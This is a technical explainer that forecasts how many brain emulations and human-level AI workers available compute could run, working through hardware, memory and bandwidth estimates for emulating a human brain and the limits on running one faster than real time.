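# How fast brain emulations and human-level AI systems could multiply: forecasts from compute and its trends

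## What is being counted, and the formula behind every forecast

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain that runs the same internal dynamics as the original. Nobody has emulated a human brain. An emulation would be software, so anyone with the file could run as many copies as the available hardware allowed. AI systems can already be copied this way. Humans take about two decades to grow up, but a population of software minds can grow as fast as the supply of computer chips, so forecasters start from the chips to estimate its size. Their estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, partly because they disagree about brains and hardware and partly because they count different things.

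### Emulations, human-level AI and digital minds

An emulation has to meet a stricter standard than a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as its target from the same inputs and starting conditions, by any method. An emulation must also reproduce the causal dynamics inside the target that lead to those outputs, down to whatever level of biological detail its builders choose. The report's example of a simulation is a language model (a program that predicts text) trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, too little to determine its internal state. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation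 would find the memory or report that it had none.

The distinction between simulation and emulation goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A footnote defines it formally. A system has an internal state, a rule that updates the state as inputs arrive, and a second rule that turns the state into output. A simulation must match the system's output within some tolerance, and an emulation must also share its update rule, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No model of a brain could meet a strict standard for long, since brains are probably chaotic and tiny initial differences would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, in which the model's error stays below the brain's own noise, so that nobody could tell its behaviour from something the original might have done.

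An emulation of a specific human mind is also called an "upload" or "em". Its builders would need an inventory of the brain's parts and connections, and rules for how each part responds to its neighbours, but they would not need to know how the brain produces thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compares the job to porting old software to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the software's language can do without understanding the software. So far the method has reached only very small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by late 2025 researchers had a complete wiring diagram of the adult fruit fly's brain and working models based on it, while the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimetre.

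Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means an AI system that is not copied from a brain and can do nearly all the cognitive work of a human professional. It is closer to being achieved than brain emulation. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results.

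"Digital mind" covers both brain emulations and mind-like AI systems, and the term does not imply that they are conscious. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller identifies digital minds by traits that an observer can check: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, learning over time, and general intelligence. A system needs several of these but not all. Shiller scores each trait from 1 to 3, adds the scores and squares the sum, so a system with a total of 10 rates as about twice as mind-like as one with 7. A program that answers hard questions but has no lasting goals or personality barely qualifies on this test, even though it might do the work of many people. Forecasters who care about labour therefore count AI workers. One AI worker is the amount of running AI that does the work of one full-time human on the tasks it can do.

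### How forecasters measure hardware

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of real numbers as a computer approximates them. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 (a million billion) per second on 16-bit numbers, and more on shorter, less precise ones. Since data centres hold many kinds of chip, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. The compute stock is all the computing capacity installed at a given time. In practice, chips run below their full rated speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) estimates that they achieve 5 to 30% of their peak when they serve a language model.

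Developers first train a model, which fixes its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and then run it, which is called inference. Population forecasts are mostly about inference, because a trained model can run in as many copies as the hardware allows. A language model reads and writes tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Producing one takes roughly two FLOP per active parameter. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, used 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

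The number of minds that hardware can run also depends on memory, because the hardware has to hold each mind's data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip can supply the FLOP/s but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. On those figures, each mouse-brain model needs four to seven chips for memory alone, so a forecast based only on FLOP/s would overestimate how many could run.

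### The population formula

Forecasts that start from hardware share one skeleton:

**N = C × f / (c × s)**

N is the number of minds running at once. C is the compute stock in FLOP/s, and f is the fraction of it that does useful work running minds, excluding other uses, idle time and inefficiency. The compute one mind needs to run in real time is c. The speed-up s is subjective time divided by clock time, so a mind with a speed-up of 10 experiences ten hours in each clock hour. It multiplies c because a brain model running ten times as fast has to make ten times as many updates per second. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the same rule to slow emulations, dividing their computing demands by the slowdown. For an AI worker, c is typically the FLOP per token multiplied by the number of tokens per second needed to keep pace with a human.

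Suppose 1% of a stock of one million H100-equivalents, or 10^21 FLOP/s, goes to minds, which gives them 10^19 FLOP/s. Here c is 10^15 FLOP/s, a round figure for a human brain that Epoch AI used in 2025 and that matches the 10^15 instructions per second Hanson assumed in 1994. The stock then supports 10,000 minds in real time, or 1,000 at ten times real time. At a tenth of real time it would support 100,000 if there were enough memory. A slow mind takes up as much memory as a fast one, so memory eventually limits how many minds can be added by slowing them down.

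Because the terms multiply, a tenfold error in any of them causes a tenfold error in N. Nobody can measure f in advance, since it depends on what people will want minds for and what else they could do with the chips. Shiller sets f at 0.01% in a moderate scenario and 0.1% in an optimistic one, and that difference alone changes N tenfold.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates add and subtract:

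**growth of N = growth of C + growth of f − growth of c − growth of s**

The sum is exact for continuously compounded rates. With yearly growth factors, you multiply and divide instead. For example, if the compute stock doubles every year, better software halves c every year, and f and s stay constant, then N quadruples every year. If the operators also double the speed of the minds they run each year, N only doubles.

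An error in c by a constant factor doesn't change the forecast growth rate, but it shifts the whole curve earlier or later. If N quadruples each year, setting c ten times too low makes the forecast about 20 months too early. Sandberg and Bostrom, using the slower hardware trends of 2008, estimated that a tenfold rise in complexity added only about five years to their dates, and concluded that exact numbers were unnecessary. That seems fair for a date decades away, but a tenfold error matters more when estimating whether a particular data centre can hold a thousand minds or ten thousand.

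The growth form also breaks down at the beginning. For human emulations, f is zero and will stay at zero until the first one works, whatever happens to C. After that, N could jump almost at once to whatever number the installed chips allow, a situation forecasters call a hardware overhang.

### Copies, individuals and hours

N is the number of running copies. Other sensible ways to count the same minds give quite different numbers. The table uses the example above and also assumes that all the minds descend from ten scanned people and that each running copy keeps thirty backups.

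| What one counts | 10,000 minds in real time | 1,000 minds at speed-up 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Stored copies | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| People originally scanned | 10 | 10 |
| Subjective hours per day | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Eight-hour workdays per day | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The total hours of labour don't depend on speed, because N × s equals C × f / c, which doesn't contain s. One mind at a speed-up of 10 does as many hours of work as ten minds in real time and uses the same amount of computation. Speed does matter for anything that depends on the number of minds, such as voting, and for work that has to happen in sequence, which one fast mind finishes sooner than ten slow ones.

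A stored copy uses disk space but no FLOP/s, so the formula doesn't limit the number of stored copies. Hanson expected uploads to keep backups against accidents and to install the latest backup in a new brain when the old brain was destroyed. The number of backups is a poor guide to the future population, because a single file can be copied to run on every available chip.

Individuals are the hardest to count. Copying a mind leaves two identical minds, which diverge as their experiences differ. If an upload makes copies at many different times, they will resemble one another to varying degrees, and Hanson wonders which of them the law should punish when one commits a crime. AI systems are hard to count even before they are copied, because one model on one cluster of chips might hold the conversations of a hundred virtual friends. Shiller would count a hundred individuals because that is how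 many the users meet, while an engineer looking at the hardware might count one.

Even an agreed count of individuals can mislead if some of them rarely run. In Shiller's projections, role-play characters and inhabitants of simulated worlds are among the most numerous digital minds. But when Shiller weights the numbers by active hours per year and by the mindedness score, virtual friends and robot pets rank highest in the median projection, mainly because they would run more continuously.

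Hours are useful to count because companies can log them. OpenAI added up the running time of the coding agents (AI programs that carry out a task over many steps) in its research organisation. Until June 2026, the agents ran for less time in total than the people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* adds that by June, users at the 99th percentile within the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, the equivalent of more than two and a half agents running around the clock. However, an hour of runtime can contain more or less than an hour of human work. OpenAI also found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed someone to step in at least once.

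### From one brain to a workforce

The early estimates dealt only with the hardware of a single brain. In 1958, John von Neumann estimated the brain's memory at 10^20 bits by assuming that it stores every nerve impulse of a lifetime. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) started from the retina, whose function engineers already knew how to imitate. The retina processes about ten images of a million points each second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina took 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. This last step is weak because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. The best experimental supercomputers of 1998 managed a few million MIPS.

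Moravec wanted to know when a machine could match one brain, but Hanson had already begun asking how many such machines there would be. Emulations need no childhood or schooling, so in Hanson's 1994 essay their population can grow as fast as factories make brains and bodies for them, if someone will pay for the production. Economics and politics then limit their numbers, rather than biology. Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a whole society on this basis, in which an employer trains one emulation for a job and copies it a million times. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, published between the essay and the book, estimates the hardware needed to run a human brain at successive levels of detail and the year in which a million dollars might buy it.

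Recent counts apply the same division to AI systems that already exist. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware in 2025 to run about 7 million AI workers on the tasks its models could do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the same compute by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain gave only about 100,000. Part of the gap arises because the 7 million are workers on eight-hour days, while the 100,000 brains run continuously and are equivalent to about 300,000 such workers.

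## The hardware needed to run one human brain in real time

The population formula needs a value for c, the computation one mind uses in real time. For a human emulation, estimates of c range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, mostly because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation has to include. Experiments on small animals could help answer that, but progress has been slow. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for almost four decades, but they still have no faithful emulation of the worm.

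### Levels of detail

The table gives three of the levels in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Its figures are the ones quoted in *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Each row includes everything in the rows above it. A spike is the electrical pulse that a neuron sends when it fires, and a synapse is a junction through which one neuron passes signals to another.

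| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of each synapse | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Also the voltages, ion concentrations and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each part | 10^25 |

The full range runs from 10^15, for a model that tracks only the average activity of neurons or groups of neurons, to 10^30, for one that follows protein complexes inside each cell. Participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the roadmap tended to expect that an emulation would need a spiking network, perhaps with some of the detail in the two lower rows, which still leaves a ten-million-fold range.

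Simulating a brain atom by atom looks infeasible for now. Zanichelli and colleagues note that such simulations typically cover picoseconds or nanoseconds of biological time, whereas an ion channel can take milliseconds to open or close. They expect atomic simulations to supply data for simpler models instead.

### Two models of the whole brain

Zanichelli and colleagues counted the operations in two models. The simpler one uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons. A single equation tracks each neuron's voltage, which rises with incoming current and leaks back towards its resting value. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. This takes 4 to 40 FLOP per neuron per simulated millisecond, so simulating the brain's 86 billion neurons in real time takes between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

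The synapses need far more computation than the neurons, because there are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron. In the simpler model, a spike arriving at a synapse produces a current that rises and decays along a fixed curve. These simulations typically advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Even one operation per synapse per step comes to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s for 170 trillion synapses. If the simpler model updates every synapse at every step, it therefore needs at least as much computation as the roadmap's spiking network.

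The "moderately complex" model divides each neuron into five connected compartments, so that its branches can behave differently from the cell body. In each compartment, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane. The synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which a synapse can weaken briefly after heavy use because spikes use up resources that take time to recover.

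The cost of each part is in the data published with the 2025 report. The calculation below comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an essay by djbinder, a user of the online forum LessWrong. The author worked with Anthropic's model Claude, which wrote most of the appendices. The hardware accounting is in one of those appendices, and some of its sums need correcting.

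| | Number | FLOP/s each | Total FLOP/s | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10^10 | 3.45 × 10^6 | 3.0 × 10^17 | 2% |
| Synapses | 1.7 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^4 | 1.36 × 10^19 | 98% |
| Whole brain | | | 1.4 × 10^19 | 100% |

These sums are right. At 10,000 steps per second, a neuron needs 345 operations per step and a synapse only 8, but synapses account for most of the computation because there are so many more of them. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives a similar figure of about 10^19 FLOP/s, and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes).

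Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 10^14 to 10^15. At the top of that range, an emulation would need about six times as much computation and memory as the table implies.

The 2025 estimate uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, which belong to the roadmap's electrophysiology level, but its total is about 700 times lower than the roadmap's 10^22. Five compartments describe a neuron only coarsely, and Zanichelli and colleagues say highly detailed models could need hundreds. They also stress that the moderately complex case is not an upper bound.

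### From operations to chips

An H100's advertised peak is about 10^15 FLOP/s, so 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s appears to require 14,000 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues used the advertised peak to compare the human brain with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s assembled by the company xAI, and concluded that the cluster was large enough.

djbinder objects that a brain simulation could not reach the advertised speed. The peak comes from tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers. Language models consist largely of such multiplications. A brain is sparse by comparison, since each neuron connects to only a couple of thousand of the other 86 billion, and a table of all possible connections would be almost entirely zeros. Each synapse also has its own small set of equations to update. This work has to run on the chip's general-purpose cores, which manage 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s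 on 32-bit numbers. Dividing by that speed gives 209,000 H100s, or two clusters the size of Colossus.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, sets a much tighter limit. A clock-driven simulation updates every synapse at every 0.1-millisecond step, so the chips have to fetch each synapse's data 10,000 times a second. At 16 bytes per synapse, the data fill 2.7 petabytes, and the chips have to read 27 million terabytes per second. An H100 reads about 3 terabytes per second, so the simulation needs about 9 million of them. One H100 takes about 27 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes, which is about 270 times as long as a step.

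djbinder nevertheless puts the clock-driven requirement at 400,000 to 1 million H100s. The upper end assumes that the chips can avoid nine tenths of the reading by reusing data they have already fetched, and the essay gives no derivation for that discount or for the lower end. Some saving is plausible. Spikes take time to travel between neurons, so a chip could fetch a synapse once and advance it several steps before another spike could reach it. But even with the full tenfold saving, bandwidth would require over four times as many chips as arithmetic does.

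### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

A clock-driven simulation updates each synapse 10,000 times a second, but neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire only about one to five times a second. Nearly all of the updates therefore involve no new spike, and most of the work is wasted. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. This works for the Tsodyks–Markram model because its three variables decay exponentially between spikes, so a program can calculate their current values in one step, however long the gap. Calculating the three exponentials takes about 75 operations, and the effect of the spike and some bookkeeping bring the total to roughly 100 per spike.

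At one spike per second, simulating a synapse then takes 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, which is 800 times less. At three spikes per second, it takes about 270 times less.

The whole simulation gains much less, because a neuron's voltages change continuously and the program still has to update them at every step:

- Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 100 = 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- Neurons: 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s, as before
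- Total: 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 44 times less than the clock-driven version

The neurons now take about 95% of the computation. In practice the saving would be smaller still, because AI chips handle scattered data inefficiently. When a neuron fires, the data for its about 2,000 synapses sit in different parts of memory and often on different chips. djbinder allows for this with a range of 10 to 50 times and a central value of 25, and considers the lower end easier to defend because published benchmarks cover only networks on a single chip. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the advantage shrinks in dense networks with high firing rates, where the program has to manage many events at once.

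Some companies make chips for event-driven work. Intel's Hala Point system, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, supports 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 such systems to match the number of neurons in a human brain, and over 1,300 to match the number of synapses.

Using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones roughly doubles the speed of an H100's general-purpose cores, to 130 × 10^12 FLOP/s. It also cuts the data for each synapse from 16 bytes to 10. Memory use falls by less than half because the program still needs 32-bit numbers to record which neurons a synapse connects. Voltages close to the firing threshold may also need 32-bit precision.

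A simulation could also leave out the weakest synapses, which is called pruning. djbinder suggests that removing the weakest 50 to 90% might reduce memory by a factor of 2 to 10, but nobody has validated this for a biophysical brain simulation. Pruning could also be a problem for an emulation, because a billion weak synapses might together hold something that matters to the person.

After these savings, the number of chips needed depends mainly on how much data each can hold. Event-driven simulation reads idle synapses less often but must still store them. djbinder's estimate includes the extra data needed for long-term learning, which doubles storage to 32 bytes per synapse, or about 5 petabytes for the whole brain. Lower precision reduces this to 3.5 petabytes, and pruning reduces it to 2 or 1. The table shows the number of chips, recalculated from the essay's assumptions.

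| Case | Saving from event-driven updates | Memory | H100s to hold the data | H100s for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, no pruning | 10-fold | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 | 23,000 |
| Central, moderate pruning | 25-fold | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 9,000 |
| Optimistic, heavy pruning | 50-fold | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 4,600 |

djbinder rounds the memory column down to 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000. The arithmetic column corrects a mistake. The essay counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice, first by halving the FLOP/s the brain needs and then by doubling the FLOP/s each chip supplies, so it gets about 5,000 chips in the central case instead of 9,000. The mistake does not affect the final range, because holding the data takes more chips than the arithmetic in every row.

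The essay also concludes that bandwidth stops being a constraint, but its own figures don't support that. At an average firing rate of one spike per second, the synapse updates move about 11 petabytes per second. About 3,600 H100s could handle that at full speed, but by the essay's estimate, scattered reads and writes would reach only 10 to 30% of full speed. That raises the requirement to between 12,000 and 36,000 chips, about as many as are needed to hold the data. Three spikes per second would require 36,000 to 109,000. Pruning would lower these numbers, since missing synapses need no updates. Even so, 40,000 H100s might be too few if the brain's average firing rate is at the high end of current estimates.

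The number of H100s needed also depends on the chip's memory, which is 80 gigabytes. Blackwell Ultra chips have 288 gigabytes each, so about 12,000 of them could hold the 3.5 petabytes needed in the pessimistic case. El Capitan, an American supercomputer and one of the world's largest scientific machines, has over 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s. On paper, that is about enough for one emulation at this level of detail.

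The chips also have to exchange spikes. In the workshop talk *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, Andregg (2023) treated processors, memory and connections between chips as separate requirements and argued that estimates often overlook the connections. Andregg put the price of networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. If each neuron fires once a second and the simulation sends a separate 8-byte message to another chip for every synapse the spike reaches, the traffic comes to about 11 million gigabits per second, which would cost about $110 million at that price. Real traffic should be lower, because neurons connect heavily to their neighbours, many of which could be on the same chip. The cost looks manageable for a project of this size. Network delays are a more serious problem, but they mainly limit how fast an emulation can run.

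### What the models leave out

Both 2025 models omit long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning and memory. Without it, an emulation could not form new memories, though djbinder thinks the emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes.

Most forms of plasticity would add little computation. In one well-studied rule, a synapse strengthens when the neuron before it fires just ahead of the neuron after it, and weakens when the order is reversed. A program only has to apply this rule when spikes occur, which takes about 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But djbinder estimates that plasticity models that track the calcium inside each synapse would double the computation, or multiply it by about five if the calcium needs updating 1,000 times a second.

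These figures assume that fairly simple learning rules are enough. Drugs, sleep, stress and genetic differences all affect learning through chemical reactions that these rules leave out. djbinder expects an emulation with slightly wrong rules to drift away from the original person, much as someone might change under long-term medication. Simulating the chemistry directly would take far too much computation. The essay cites a 2025 simulation of one set of reactions in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse usually sits. Simulating ten seconds of biological time took about 2,400 core-hours. At that rate, simulating just one of the brain's trillions of spines in real time would take the work of almost 900,000 processor cores.

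Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. Both models omit them, and neither Zanichelli and colleagues nor djbinder estimates what they would add. Their concentrations change slowly compared with spikes, so tracking them region by region should require little hardware. Recording how sensitive each synapse is to each chemical would require more, because every additional 16-bit number per synapse takes up 0.34 petabytes, the memory of about 4,000 H100s.

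The models also leave out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which support neurons and may take part in signalling. The brain has roughly as many glia as neurons. If each needed as much computation as a five-compartment neuron, glia would add 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 2% of the clock-driven total but would nearly double the event-driven total. The true figure is probably much smaller, because glial signals are slow enough that a program could update them less often.

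More detailed neurons could require more compute than any of these additions. Event-driven methods save little of the compute that neurons need, so a model with 500 compartments per neuron instead of five would need about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 230,000 H100s, even if its synapses needed no compute. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations. If they are wrong, the range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips is much too low.

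All these estimates cover only running an emulation. Its builders would first have to fit the model to measurements of a real brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues found the costs of fitting too variable to estimate.

### Matching the brain's performance

Many AI forecasters use 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain. This is an estimate of the computation that would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software, rather than to emulate the brain. In *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts.

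Carlsmith used four methods and gave most weight to the mechanistic one, which adds up the computation needed to reproduce how brain cells signal. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes pass through synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Allowing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each neuron to determine when it fires gives the same range, and Carlsmith thinks learning plausibly fits within it too. Other kinds of signalling, including signalling through glia and slow-acting chemicals, may matter to the brain's abilities, but Carlsmith doubts they add much computation, because they are slower, less precise or less common.

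The functional method starts with the computing power needed to do the job of one part of the brain, where computers can already do that job, and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec's estimate from the retina was an early example. Carlsmith points out that besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that more fully predict the retina's output use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, which scales to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith also used an image classifier as a stand-in for part of the visual cortex. This gives between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, depending on how much of the cortex's work the classifier does and how far it falls short of human vision. Carlsmith calls some of the inputs "very made-up".

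The limit method uses physics to estimate an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. A computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The brain does not have to work like an ordinary computer, so matching it could in principle require more than this. Several of the experts were nevertheless confident that the true requirement is far lower.

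The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. AI Impacts estimated that signals in the brain cross 0.18 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^14 connections per second. If the brain has the same ratio of computation to communication as a supercomputer, it performs 0.9 × 10^16 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not checked whether that assumption holds. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, made a rougher comparison with a single Nvidia V100 chip, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

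The methods therefore disagree by several orders of magnitude. Carlsmith found the reasons for an estimate below the mechanistic range more convincing than those for one above it, partly because evolution had to work with slow cells and a tight energy budget and could not redesign the brain from scratch. The most striking evidence for a higher estimate is a neural network trained to imitate a single neuron in detail. Using one such network for every neuron could take about 10^21 FLOP/s, but the network may use much more computation than the job requires.

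Carlsmith compares estimating the compute needed to match the human brain to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by looking at an existing bridge. If the existing bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use fewer. AI developers are free to use a more efficient design than the brain's, but the builder of an emulation has to copy the existing one, because the aim is to preserve how a particular brain works as well as what it can do.

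The two kinds of estimate are closer than they look. The moderately complex model's 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s is 14,000 times Carlsmith's 10^15, but Carlsmith counts operations per spike, as an event-driven simulation does. Counting this way lowers the model's requirement to 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about three times the top of the mechanistic range. If the model also uses integrate-and-fire neurons instead of five-compartment ones, and each spike requires 1 to 10 operations per synapse, the total falls to between 5 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The simplest event-driven emulation would therefore need about as much arithmetic as Carlsmith's central estimate.

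A brain emulation would still need far more memory than an AI system that only has to match the brain's performance. djbinder estimates that it takes about 100 bits to specify a synapse, including what it connects and how strongly. For 170 trillion synapses, that is about 2 petabytes, or the memory of roughly 27,000 H100s. Even one byte per synapse would fill the memory of about 2,100 H100s. djbinder suggests that training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation might reduce the hardware needed, but it is unclear how much of the person the smaller network would preserve.

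A requirement of 10^15 FLOP/s works out to one H100 per brain at the chip's advertised speed. This figure is a defensible starting point for forecasts of human-level AI. But if an emulation needs the moderately complex model, using the same figure for emulations would overestimate how many a data centre could run by a factor of more than 10,000.

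## How much faster than real time an emulation could run

The estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s per emulation assumes that the emulation runs in real time. An operator can run a second copy by adding a second set of chips, since the two copies run independently. Making one copy run twice as fast is harder, because a brain's state at each moment depends on its state just before. A computer has to work through the time steps in order, so extra chips speed up the emulation only if they shorten each step.

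### The time budget for each step

Every chip has to finish its share of each step, which covers 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, before the next step begins. To run in real time, the emulation has to complete each step within 100 microseconds. This limit shrinks in proportion to the speed-up, to 10 microseconds at ten times real time and 1 microsecond at 100 times.

Suppose an emulation runs on 20,000 H100s and uses the five-compartment neurons described earlier, which take 345 operations per step:

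- Neurons per chip: 86 × 10^9 / 20,000 = 4.3 million
- Operations per chip per step: 4.3 × 10^6 × 345 = 1.5 × 10^9
- Time at 130 × 10^12 FLOP/s: 11.4 microseconds

If the chips did nothing else, the emulation could run about 9 times faster than real time. But they also have to update synapses and exchange spikes, and allowing another 9 microseconds for that reduces the speed to about 5 times real time.

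Even 5 times real time looks optimistic, because this calculation ignores the time each chip spends moving data to and from memory. At one spike per neuron per second, and with the moderate pruning assumed for 20,000 chips, each chip has to move about 310 gigabytes of synapse data per second to run in real time. An H100 can move 3,000 gigabytes per second, but scattered access cuts that to between 300 and 900, enough for 1 to 3 times real time. At three spikes per neuron per second, the emulation would run in real time at best.

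The neurons' own variables add to the memory traffic. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations have four variables per compartment, so a five-compartment neuron has 20. At two bytes each, the variables for the 4.3 million neurons on a chip fill 172 megabytes. Reading and rewriting them at every step would take about 115 microseconds, which alone is slower than real time. A chip could avoid most of this traffic by advancing each neuron several steps per read, as with synapses.

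Ye (2026) solved the same problem at a much smaller scale in *FPGAFly*, simulating a fruit fly's central nervous system of 166,700 neurons on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured for a particular task. Keeping the neurons' variables in external memory would have required 6.7 times the memory's bandwidth, so Ye compressed each neuron's state from 41 bits to 24 to fit them all on the chip.

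Delays in communication between chips also limit the speed, because even a small message takes time to arrive. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) gives a delay of 5 microseconds for an older version of InfiniBand, a common data-centre network, and 0.5 microseconds for a modern one. At 100 times real time, a single round trip on the modern network would take up all the time available for a simulation step. GPUs hit a limit sooner, because starting a program on one takes at least 2.5 microseconds. One widely used simulator starts four programs per step, which alone limits it to about ten times real time, however many GPUs it has.

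The network limits speed less than it seems to, because spikes also take time to travel through a real brain, and a simulator can use this delay to deliver them. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a human-scale simulation on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. Spikes sent between processes have an average of 76 time steps to arrive, although the shortest delay is one step. At 100 times real time, 76 steps would last 76 microseconds, while one hop across LineShine's network takes about 1 microsecond. Long-range connections would therefore leave plenty of time for communication, but neurons with the shortest delays between them would have to share a chip.

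### What extra chips buy

Adding chips leaves each one with fewer neurons to update. The table assumes that the arithmetic divides perfectly among the chips, but that each step has a fixed overhead for starting programs and exchanging spikes. An overhead of 9 microseconds matches the example above, and 1 microsecond is about one round trip on a modern network. The table measures computing use in chip-hours per subjective hour. Memory traffic would increase the chip-hours in every row, but it also divides among the chips, so it would not change the maximum speed.

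| H100s | Speed with 9 µs overhead | Cost | Speed with 1 µs overhead | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4.9 | 4,100 | 8.1 | 2,500 |
| 40,000 | 6.8 | 5,900 | 15 | 2,700 |
| 100,000 | 8.9 | 11,300 | 30 | 3,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.8 | 92,300 | 81 | 12,300 |

With the smaller overhead, five times as many chips make the emulation almost four times as fast, and each subjective hour takes a third more chip time. With the larger overhead, the same chips less than double the speed, and each subjective hour takes almost three times as much chip time. An operator who needed more work done, but not sooner, would do better to use the extra chips to run more copies.

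In real simulations, adding computers increases speed almost proportionally at first, then by less. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled the number of computers running their whole-brain model, from 4,608 to 18,432, it ran about 3.8 times as fast. A model half that size scaled almost as well up to 9,216 computers, but efficiency dropped to 71% at 18,432 because the computers finished computing before they finished communicating. Small networks reach this point with far fewer computers. In one test that Senk and colleagues review, adding a second computer made a simulation of about 77,000 neurons only 26% faster and increased the energy used per synaptic event (one spike passing through one synapse) by 45%.

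Slowing an emulation down does not save money either. It still fills the same memory, so at a tenth of real time each subjective hour would take ten times as many chip-hours as at real time. If the emulation can wait, the operator could save money by moving it to disk between sessions and letting others use the chips. It would still think at full speed while running.

### How fast brain simulations run today

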